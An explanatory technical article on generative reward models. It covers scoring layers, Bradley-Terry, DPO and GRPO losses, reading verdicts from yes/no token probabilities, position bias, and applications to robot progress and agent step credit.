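# Generative reward models: judging by token probabilities and written reasoning

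## Reward models and the scores they usually give

A reward model scores the answers of another model. Developers of large language models use the scores to train a model toward answers that people prefer or that are correct, and to pick the best of several answers to one question. Most reward models are language models whose last step is an added scoring layer that outputs one number per answer. These are usually called discriminative reward models. A generative reward model (GenRM) differs only in that last step, where it gives its judgement as text instead. Its score comes from that text or from the probability of a judging word such as "Yes". In 2024, two groups trained models of this kind under the name GenRM: Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues in *Generative Verifiers*, and Mahan, Phung and colleagues in *Generative Reward Models*.

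### Choosing answers and supplying rewards

The simplest use of a reward model is Best-of-N. A language model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the answer with the highest score is selected. Suppose a language model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of eight attempts is right is then 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A perfect reward model would therefore raise the success rate from 30% to about 94%, while one that scored at random would leave it at 30%. Best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest, so a reward model can do well even if its scores are badly scaled.

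Reinforcement learning makes heavier demands. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. When the reward model has learned from people's comparisons of answers, the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its usual objective as

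$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

where x is the question, y an answer that the policy π_θ has written, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there partly because a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from. A policy free to wander can end up producing text on which the scores mean very little.

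### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents the text at its latest position. An output matrix turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

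$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write text, the system draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the computation again on the longer text. It can also divide the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a temperature near 0 makes the most probable token almost certain.

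Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example responses. For each token of the example, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the three-token case, the loss is 0.41 if the example continues with the most probable token and 2.41 if it continues with the least probable one. Training reduces the loss by raising the logit of the correct token relative to the others. Pretraining on large bodies of text uses the same loss. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that fine-tuning leaves the prompt tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to respond rather than reproduce users' questions.

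The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. Chain-of-thought reasoning uses this by having the model write intermediate steps before its final answer, so the answer's probabilities depend on those steps as well as on the question.

### The scoring layer and its training

A discriminative reward model uses the same network as a language model up to the hidden state, but replaces the output matrix with a scoring layer. This layer is a single row of weights that turns the hidden state at the end of the answer into one number, r(x, y). With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the output matrix has about 524 million weights, while the scoring layer has 4,096. Developers usually add the scoring layer to a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, then train the resulting model on judged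 answers.

Some reward models produce the score differently. For their discriminative baseline, Zhang and colleagues reserve one special vocabulary token and pass its logit through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lambert also describes variants that give a score at every token or at the end of each reasoning step, whereas the standard design gives one score for the whole answer.

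The training loss depends on the kind of judgement in the data. In mathematics, an answer is often either correct or incorrect, so binary cross-entropy is a suitable loss. If r is the score after the sigmoid, the loss is −log r for a correct answer and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is not. A model trained this way learns to output an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

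Judgements of helpfulness or style more often come as comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The standard treatment goes back to a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

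$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

Training maximises the probability of the comparisons that annotators actually made, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected answer 0.3. The difference is 1.2, the sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −1.2, the modelled probability of the annotator's choice would be 0.23, and the loss would be 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference would also be larger in magnitude, 0.77 instead of 0.23, so a wrongly ordered pair pushes the weights more than three times as hard as a correctly ordered pair with the same gap.

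Adding 10 to both scores leaves their difference at 1.2 and the loss unchanged. Scores trained on comparisons therefore have no natural zero. A score of 1.5 can be used to compare an answer with other answers to the same question, but not to tell whether the answer is good. Practitioners commonly address this by shifting the scores so that they average zero, or by subtracting the score of a reference answer.

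### Prompted judges and benchmarks

A language model can also judge answers without special training. In this approach, called LLM-as-a-judge, the model receives a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and some criteria, and gives a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

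Two formats recur throughout the literature: pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one answer by itself, and pairwise judging, in which it sees two answers and picks the better one. Pairwise judging can pick up small differences that pointwise scores miss, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 32 answers make 496 pairs. It also suffers from position bias, meaning that the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. These were hard cases, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, and the models are long out of date. It is still sensible to judge both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

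Preference benchmarks measure how often a reward model or a judge ranks the better answer first. RewardBench, the earliest for reward models, has 2,985 prompts in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Each prompt has two answers, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one correct answer against three incorrect ones in five of its six domains, so guessing scores 25% there. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers to others.

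When Malik and colleagues published their results in mid-2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, a discriminative model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average score, at 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that they prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Gemini scored 12 points higher than Skywork in mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%) but 18 points lower in spotting off-topic or unresponsive answers.

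A high benchmark score is decent evidence that a reward model can pick out good answers, but poor evidence that training against it will go well. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated closely with success in Best-of-N, which is unsurprising because the two tasks are nearly the same. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results less well, because performance could fall sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model scored highly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among top models, between scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policy after RLHF.

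### DPO and GRPO

Two training algorithms come up repeatedly in work on generative reward models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It starts from the penalised objective above. For the policy that maximises that objective, the reward of an answer equals β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the question. In a comparison of two answers to the same question the extra term cancels, so the log-ratio can stand in for the score in the Bradley-Terry loss:

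$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_c is the chosen text and y_r is the rejected one. Training makes the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected text, measured against the reference model, and has the strongest effect on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The texts can be written judgements as well as answers to users' questions.

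Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, especially popular for reasoning tasks. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to predict how much reward to expect, and credits the policy with the excess. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, saves the cost of that network by comparing answers with one another. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in the original experiments), the reward model scores each, and each answer's advantage is its standardised reward:

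$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.31, dividing by the group size as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), so the advantages are 1.30, 0.65, −0.97 and −0.97. Rewards of 0.54, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.47 would give the same advantages, because standardising removes the scale and keeps only the relative spacing. If all four rewards were equal, no answer would score above the mean and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

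Some critics object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all answers get the same reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, a single correct answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each of four correct answers among eight has an advantage of 1. These critics would only subtract the mean. Lambert points out that this gives less weight to questions with one rare success, which may be the hard ones from which the policy has most to learn.

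### What the scoring layer leaves unused

A discriminative reward model reads the answer, computes a hidden state and outputs a number, without having to write anything. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the usual complaints that the number comes without an explanation, and that training the network for a task so unlike next-token prediction may damage what it had learned and hurt its judgement on unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize that the design doesn't use the model's ability to generate text.

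In one example, a songwriter spends 4 hours writing, half as long recording and 90 minutes editing, and the task is to find the percentage of the time spent editing. The proposed solution correctly totals 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 without converting the minutes to hours, and gets 12% instead of 20%. The discriminative reward model gave this solution a score of 0.84. It could not redo the division before scoring, and its score does not show where the error is.

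The Skywork model topped RewardBench 2 without generating any text, so a reward model that doesn't use its ability to write is not necessarily at a disadvantage. But writing plausibly helps with checking a calculation, and a language model that keeps its output matrix can already write. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the scoring layer and took the score from the probability of the word "Yes".

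## Reading a judgement from token probabilities

A direct GenRM gives its verdict in a single token, without writing any reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues build its input from three pieces of text: the question, the proposed answer and the prompt "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token:

$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Here x is the question, y the answer and I the prompt. Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on judged answers, with "Yes" as the target after a correct answer and "No" after an incorrect one. The target is a single token, so the loss for each example is just −log p(Yes) or −log p(No). If the model gives 0.54 to "Yes" and 0.12 to "No", the loss is 0.62 when the answer is correct and 2.12 when it is not. Zhang and colleagues train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so favouring one word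 regardless of the answer does not lower the average loss.

The probability a model assigns to "Yes" is more useful for choosing among answers than a written "Yes" or "No", because it can rank answers that would get the same word. Suppose the model would write "Yes" for five of eight answers to a question, and only two of the five are correct. A random choice among the five is right 40% of the time. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.91, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.52, picking the highest does better than 40% as long as correct answers tend to get higher probabilities. The probabilities also help when the model would write "No" for all eight, since an answer at 0.45 is still more likely to be correct than one at 0.02. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer gets the same word, whereas unequal probabilities still give the answers different advantages.

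### Equivalence with a linear classifier

The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" both come from the softmax, and both have the same denominator, a sum over the whole vocabulary. Dividing p(Yes) by the total for the two words cancels that denominator:

$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}} = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})$$

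Each logit is the product of the hidden state h with one row of the output matrix, so z_Yes = w_Yes · h and z_No = w_No · h (leaving out bias terms, which most current language models do not have in this layer). Therefore

$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})} = \sigma\big((w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h\big)$$

With p(Yes) = 0.54 and p(No) = 0.12, the two probabilities sum to 0.66, so the renormalised score is 0.54/0.66, or about 0.818. The difference between the logits is log(0.54/0.12), about 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is also about 0.818.

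A scoring layer followed by a sigmoid computes σ(w · h), where w is its single row of weights. A direct GenRM computes the same function with w_Yes − w_No in place of w. Both are linear classifiers on the hidden state, so a direct GenRM can't draw any distinction that a scoring layer on the same network couldn't. But a new scoring layer usually starts from random weights, while w_Yes − w_No comes from pretraining, during which the model learned in what contexts people write "Yes" and "No".

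*GLiDE* (2026) describes a model that makes this construction explicit. Its developers keep only the hidden state at the last prompt token, a list of 5,120 numbers, and replace an output layer covering 248,000 tokens with a matrix of 255 rows. Each row is copied from the old layer's row for one option code, such as the letter A. Before further training, option A therefore gets the same logit that the language model gave to the token "A".

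The fine-tuning loss also splits neatly into two parts. For a correct answer,

$$-\log p(\text{Yes}) = -\log \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}) - \log\big(p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})\big)$$

In the example, the total of 0.62 is 0.20 from the first term plus 0.42 from the second. The first term is the binary cross-entropy that developers use to train a discriminative verifier. The second falls as the model moves probability onto the two verdict words. After enough training, nearly all the probability is on "Yes" and "No", so renormalising hardly matters. In an untrained model it can matter a good deal. An answer with p(Yes) = 0.60 and p(No) = 0.38 scores higher than the earlier one on raw probability (0.60 against 0.54) but lower after renormalising (0.61 against 0.82).

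A direct GenRM has the same form as a discriminative model built on the same network, so if it judges better, the cause must be the starting weights or the training.

### Comparing two answers

For pairwise judging, the prompt contains the question and both answers, labelled A and B, and the verdict token is the label of the better one. Mahan and colleagues train their direct version on preference data with the loss −log p(label of the chosen answer). The score is p(A | x, y₁, y₂), and renormalising over the two labels gives

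$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(z_A - z_B) = \sigma\big((w_A - w_B) \cdot h(x, y_1, y_2)\big)$$

This looks like the Bradley-Terry formula, but there the two scores come from separate runs of the network, one for each answer. Here a single hidden state depends on both answers, so the pairwise form is more general. Bradley-Terry scores always put answers in a consistent order, whereas a pairwise judge can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. People's preferences are sometimes circular too, but a judge that produces such cycles by mistake is awkward to use for ranking.

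Without fine-tuning, a model may judge poorly in this format. Mahan and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as a direct pairwise judge with no further training, and it agreed with 52.25% of the comparisons in a general preference dataset, barely above chance. Fine-tuning on the label token raised agreement to between 73% and 74%.

Using one hidden state to judge both answers makes position bias possible. With Bradley-Terry scores, swapping the answers turns a probability of 0.7 into exactly 0.3. A pairwise judge doesn't guarantee this, because it may favor whichever answer comes first, or the letter A itself. The bias probably arises partly because language models process text from left to right, so the model represents the first answer without access to the second. *GLiDE* removes this restriction and lets every token draw on the whole prompt, but its model can then no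 longer write text.

The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and average:

$$\bar{P}(y_1 \succ y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p(A \mid x, y_1, y_2) + p(B \mid x, y_2, y_1)\,\big]$$

The second term uses B because the first answer carries that label after the swap. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.70 in the original order and 0.55 after the swap. It would write "A" both times, so under a rule that counts only consistent wins, the result would be a tie. But the probabilities show a slight preference for the first answer, which got 0.70 in one order and 0.45 in the other, for an average of 0.575.

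To see why the swap works, let d be the judge's real preference for the first answer and b a constant push toward label A, both measured in logits. The logit gap z_A − z_B is d + b in the original order and −d + b after the swap. For the probabilities above, the gaps are 0.85 and 0.20. Half their difference gives d = 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58, and half their sum gives b = 0.52, so the bias was larger than the preference. If the push is equally strong in both orders, averaging logits removes b exactly and averaging probabilities removes most of it. Either way, each comparison takes two runs instead of one.

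### Ratings

A judge can also rate an answer on a scale, with a digit as the verdict token. Taking only the most probable digit throws away much of the distribution. The alternative is a mean of the ratings, each weighted by its probability:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k k \cdot p(k \mid x, y, I)$$

where the sum runs over the allowed ratings and the probabilities are renormalised over them. Suppose one answer gets ratings of 6, 7 and 8 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gets them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Both have 7 as the most probable rating. Their means are 7.2 and 6.8, so the mean separates two answers that the written digit would leave tied.

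The mean treats the steps of the scale as equally large, so going from 2 to 3 counts as much as going from 8 to 9. It also hides how spread out the distribution is, because a judge split evenly between 2 and 8 gives the same score as one that is certain of 5. The scale also has to suit the tokenizer. If "10" consists of the tokens "1" and "0", the probability of "1" at the first position combines the probabilities of ratings 1 and 10. A scale from 0 to 9 or from 1 to 5 avoids this problem.

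### Practical failures

The formulas assume that the model is about to give its verdict and that the verdict is a single known token. Either assumption can fail, especially if the model has not been trained for the task.

A model may divide its probability for "Yes" among several tokens, because vocabularies usually contain "Yes" and "yes" separately, often along with versions that begin with a space. The 0.54 in the example above could be 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.24 for "yes", in which case a program that looked up only "Yes" would understate the score. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) and *System1-Arena* (2026) therefore add the probabilities of the two casings for each verdict. A verdict word that takes up several tokens causes a different problem, because its first token may also begin other words. *General Decision Models* (2026) avoids this by labelling the options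 A, B, C and so on, continuing with AA and AB, and keeping only labels that the tokenizer stores as single tokens.

The meaning of the word matters too. A developer might define "Yes" to mean that the answer contains an error, but the starting weights reflect how people ordinarily use the word. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) finds that an option's label overrides the definition supplied with it, which is a good reason to choose words whose everyday meaning matches the verdict.

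Probability can also go to tokens that are not verdicts. Models tuned for conversation often start a reply with "The" or "Based on", which leaves little probability for "Yes" and "No". If p(Yes) is 0.003 and p(No) is 0.001, renormalising gives a confident-looking 0.75 that rests on only 0.4% of the model's probability. Checking the total probability of the verdict words before renormalising catches this. A better prompt often prevents it. For example, the prompt in *General Decision Models* ends with "The correct answer is (", which makes a label by far the most natural continuation.

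Chat templates can disrupt the reading in a similar way. A chat template is the set of markers that divides a conversation into turns, and conversational models expect it. In a robotics study, *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) found that wrapping the same prompt in a chat template lowered the average rank correlation between scores and real progress from 0.945 to 0.500 for one model and from 0.652 to 0.523 for another. The reading can still work with a template. *System1-Arena* uses templates, instructs the model to reply with the label only, and reads the probabilities where the reply begins. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which writes a reasoning message first, the program has to read them after that message. A trained GenRM should get the format it had in training.

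The developer needs access to the token probabilities. Some commercial interfaces return only text, and others return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, so an unlikely verdict may be missing. The developer can still ask for the verdict many times and count how often each word comes up, but this is expensive and imprecise. If the true probability of "Yes" is 0.8, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.09, which is too large to distinguish an answer at 0.80 from one at 0.84.

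### Forerunners

Reading a classification from the output layer predates the name GenRM. *Our Own Jev* (2026) traces the method to monoT5, a 2020 system for ranking documents in search, and to prompt-based fine-tuning, in which a chosen word stands for each class. monoT5 receives a query and a document, predicts "true" or "false", and ranks documents by the probability of "true". A direct GenRM is very similar, with a question in place of the query and an answer in place of the document.

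Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to checking a model's own answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a language model a question and an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true or false, and called the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). For large models, P(True) was a reasonably good guide to whether the answer was correct, and it improved when the model saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

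The pairwise form appeared the same year in *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a language model a conversation, a written principle and two possible replies, labelled A and B, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. They then used the normalised probabilities of the two letters as targets for training an ordinary preference model. A target of 0.6 for A showed that the case was close, which a hard choice of A would have hidden.

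Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced the weighted mean of ratings in *G-Eval*, a method for judging summaries and dialogue. They noticed that models rating on a short scale gave many texts the same integer, and used the mean to distinguish those texts. GPT-4's interface didn't reveal its probabilities at the time, so for that model they took 20 samples and used the frequency of each rating instead.

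In all of this later work, the judge was a general language model not trained for the task. The direct GenRM adds fine-tuning on the verdict token. Two studies from 2026 went back to judges without task-specific training and used their probabilities as rewards.

### Robot progress from the word "True"

A robot learning to fold a towel or stack cubes benefits from feedback during the attempt as well as at the end, but writing a reward function for every task is laborious. Generative Value Learning (GVL), an earlier method that needs no training, shows a video-language model the frames of an attempt in shuffled order and prompts it to write a progress percentage for each. GVL works fairly well with Google's Gemini but badly with open models. Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models understood the videos well enough but were bad at writing numbers.

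Their method, TOPReward, avoids writing altogether. The model receives the video up to time t and a text stating that it shows a robot completing a given task, followed by a request to decide whether the statement is true. The reward is

$$r_t = \log p_\theta(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{ instruction})$$

To get a progress curve, they compute this reward for increasingly long portions of the video and rescale the results so the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Rescaling requires the complete video, so a robot that needs feedback while still moving would have to use the unscaled reward.

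The main test used 497 successful attempts at 113 tasks by four kinds of robot. It measured the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, which is 1 if the score rises throughout. With Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward reached 0.942 and GVL 0.316. With Molmo2-8B, another open model, TOPReward reached 0.619 and GVL roughly zero. Robometer-4B, a reward model trained on robot data, scored 0.858. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.864 with TOPReward, lower than the 8B version. On a separate collection of 33 robot datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with GVL (0.572) than with TOPReward (0.430), which may be partly because Google's interface imposes a chat template.

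Rank correlation on successful attempts is a lenient measure, because a reward that tracked only elapsed time would score 1. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the reward depended on the instruction. The average log-probability of "True" at the end of the video was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. The model gave "True" a fairly low probability even when the task was finished, but the ratio between the two cases is large enough for ranking.

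They also tested whether the probabilities could tell 150 successful attempts from 129 failed ones, using log p(True) − log p(False) and log p(Yes) − log p(No), which are the logit gaps of the linear classifier above. The score combined the rise in the True/False gap from the start of the video to the end with the Yes/No gap for the full video. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time with the 32B model and 93.9% with the 8B model, compared with 93.0% for Robometer's trained success detector. They chose "True" as the verdict word for the main reward because, of all the tokens, it had the largest difference in average probability between successful and failed attempts. Choosing the word therefore required labelled attempts, although the method involves no training.

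As a practical test, the group collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and trained a robot policy to imitate them, giving more weight to moments when the reward rose. The weighted policy beat plain imitation on all six tasks. Its total score over 60 trials, including credit for partly completed tasks, was 40.7, compared with 28.7 for plain imitation. Each task had only ten trials, so the individual gains are uncertain, and one is smaller than a single success.

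### Credit for single steps

Fan, Zheng and colleagues applied yes/no probabilities to language models that act as agents. An agent may take 50 steps to find a potato, heat it and put it on a table, and it usually gets a single reward at the end. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, and when all attempts at a task fail, the agent learns nothing from them. In the first round of training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, all eight failed on 14 of 16.

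Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, fill the gap with a method called DM-PRM. For each step of an attempt they put one question to a judge: "did THIS step make progress toward completing the task?" The judge returns a probability p, which they standardise against the other steps taken in all attempts at the same task and add to the usual advantage:

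$$A = A_{\text{RL}} + w \cdot \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities, and w sets the weight of the step credit. The floor of 0.1 keeps tiny differences from becoming large credits when the probabilities are nearly equal.

The judge is Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe AI. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the company's founder describes a new architecture that doesn't write text and returns only structured answers with probabilities. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the name "decision model" and objects that such a model can't give a reason for its number. Microsoft has since released its own decision model for evaluating AI systems. Kim and Qardahji (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, present it as an alternative to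 judges that write a paragraph when the user needs only an answer and a degree of confidence. Because Jev is closed and its probabilities may not come from token logits, DM-PRM is closely related to the direct GenRM but not clearly an instance of it. The decision models in *General Decision Models* and *Our Own Jev* do read label tokens from ordinary language models and could presumably replace Jev, though Fan and colleagues didn't test them.

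The policy in their experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They added the step credit to GRPO and to two methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, that already estimate the value of individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after 150 rounds of training, without and with the credit.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
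|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

The gains over GRPO are large and appeared in all three ALFWorld runs. On WebShop, the gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller than the differences between runs of the same method. Most of WebShop's standard test goals also occur in training. On a split with no shared goals, the credit still raised GRPO from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run of each. Judging the steps took less than 2% of the training time on ALFWorld and cost under $20 per run.

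The probabilities were informative even in groups where every attempt had failed. In those groups, going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up 21% of all steps, but 93% of the tenth of steps with the highest credit. On ALFWorld, the kind of step explained 39% of the variance in the probabilities and the outcome only 7%, so the probabilities did not merely repeat the outcome, even though the judge sees how each attempt ended. Another agent was trained with a simple rule that gave credit to any valid, non-repeated action with some effect. After 60 rounds it solved 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for plain GRPO and 72% with Jev's credit, because it had learned to look around and check its inventory.

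Using the raw probabilities caused a problem on WebShop. An untrained agent tends to buy the wrong product, so Jev gave purchases an average of 0.08 and searches 0.46, against 0.20 for all steps. If the standard deviation were 0.25, a typical search would get a credit of +1.04 and a typical purchase −0.48. Even if each judgement is reasonable, together they teach the agent to keep searching and never buy. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 attempts within three rounds. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases, and by lowering w from 1 to 0.3.

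The judge needed no training but did need instructions written for each environment. The ALFWorld question states what counts as progress, and the authors chose the WebShop wording from four candidates by testing them on attempts whose good and bad steps they already knew. Rewording the ALFWorld question made little difference in familiar rooms but lowered the success rate in new rooms from 82.9% to 77.1% after 60 rounds, again with one run for each wording.

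## Why next-token judging suits a language model, and how far the evidence goes

Although a direct GenRM computes the same kind of function as a scoring layer, Zhang et al. and later researchers give four reasons to expect generative judges to do better. First, judging by next token reuses what the language model learned in pretraining and instruction tuning. Second, one model can learn both to solve problems and to judge solutions, and each skill may improve the other. Third, the judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Fourth, it may lose less accuracy on data unlike its training data. Each reason needs its own test, because when a reasoning GenRM beats a discriminative model, the written reasoning could account for the whole difference.

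### Reusing what the model already knows

A GenRM's weights for "Yes" and "No" come from pretraining, and instruction tuning has taught the model to answer questions about a text in its prompt. A new scoring layer has neither advantage, so it must learn from the judged answers alone whether to score correctness, politeness or brevity. A developer can change a GenRM's judging standard by changing the prompt, to the extent that the model can still follow instructions after fine-tuning.

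If this head start matters much, a direct GenRM should beat a discriminative model trained on the same judged answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on three tasks. Two were joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically, with judges trained on lists of two to four words and tested on longer ones. The third was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In Best-of-N, the direct GenRM did about as well as the discriminative model or slightly better. The slight lead could also come from a difference in training, because their GenRMs also train on correct solutions by default and the discriminative models do not.

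The letter task had about 50,000 judged answers and the sorting task about 100,000. That gives a randomly initialized scoring layer many examples to learn from, which may have hidden some of next-token judging's initial advantage.

Pretrained knowledge does not make training unnecessary either. Zhang and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to reason about each solution and took a vote over 32 attempts, but it chose worse answers than the less capable Gemma models they fine-tuned to judge with written reasoning.

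### One model that solves and judges

A GenRM keeps its output matrix, so the same weights can learn to write solutions and to judge them. Zhang and colleagues add the two fine-tuning losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GenRM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(D_{\mathrm{verify}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(D_{\mathrm{correct}})$$

D_verify contains judged answers, and the training target is either the verdict alone or a rationale followed by the verdict. D_correct contains problems with correct solutions, and the model learns to write the solution from the problem alone. The constant λ sets the weight given to the solutions. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1/3 for the word tasks and 1/4 for GSM8K.

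Adding correct solutions to the training data improved judging on every task, for both direct and reasoning GenRMs, compared with training on judgements only (λ = 0). Intermediate values of λ worked best, and too much solution data made judging worse. This may be partly because a 100-token solution gives the model 100 tokens to predict and a direct verdict gives it one, so solution-writing can easily dominate training.

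Training on judgements as well as solutions also made models better at solving problems. They got at least one of N attempts right more often than models trained on solutions alone. But these judgements included written rationales. For the letter task, a program generated rationales that spell out each name and check its last letter, so they come close to demonstrating how to do the task. The improvement was larger on the word tasks than on GSM8K, where a language model had written the rationales and some contained errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning to say "Yes" or "No" alone makes a model better at solving problems.

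A judge can also benefit from learning to write answers that nobody has checked. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a pairwise direct GenRM for general preferences in two stages. In the first, the model learns to write both answers of a pair, given the question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}} = -\log p_\theta(y_a, y_b \mid x)$$

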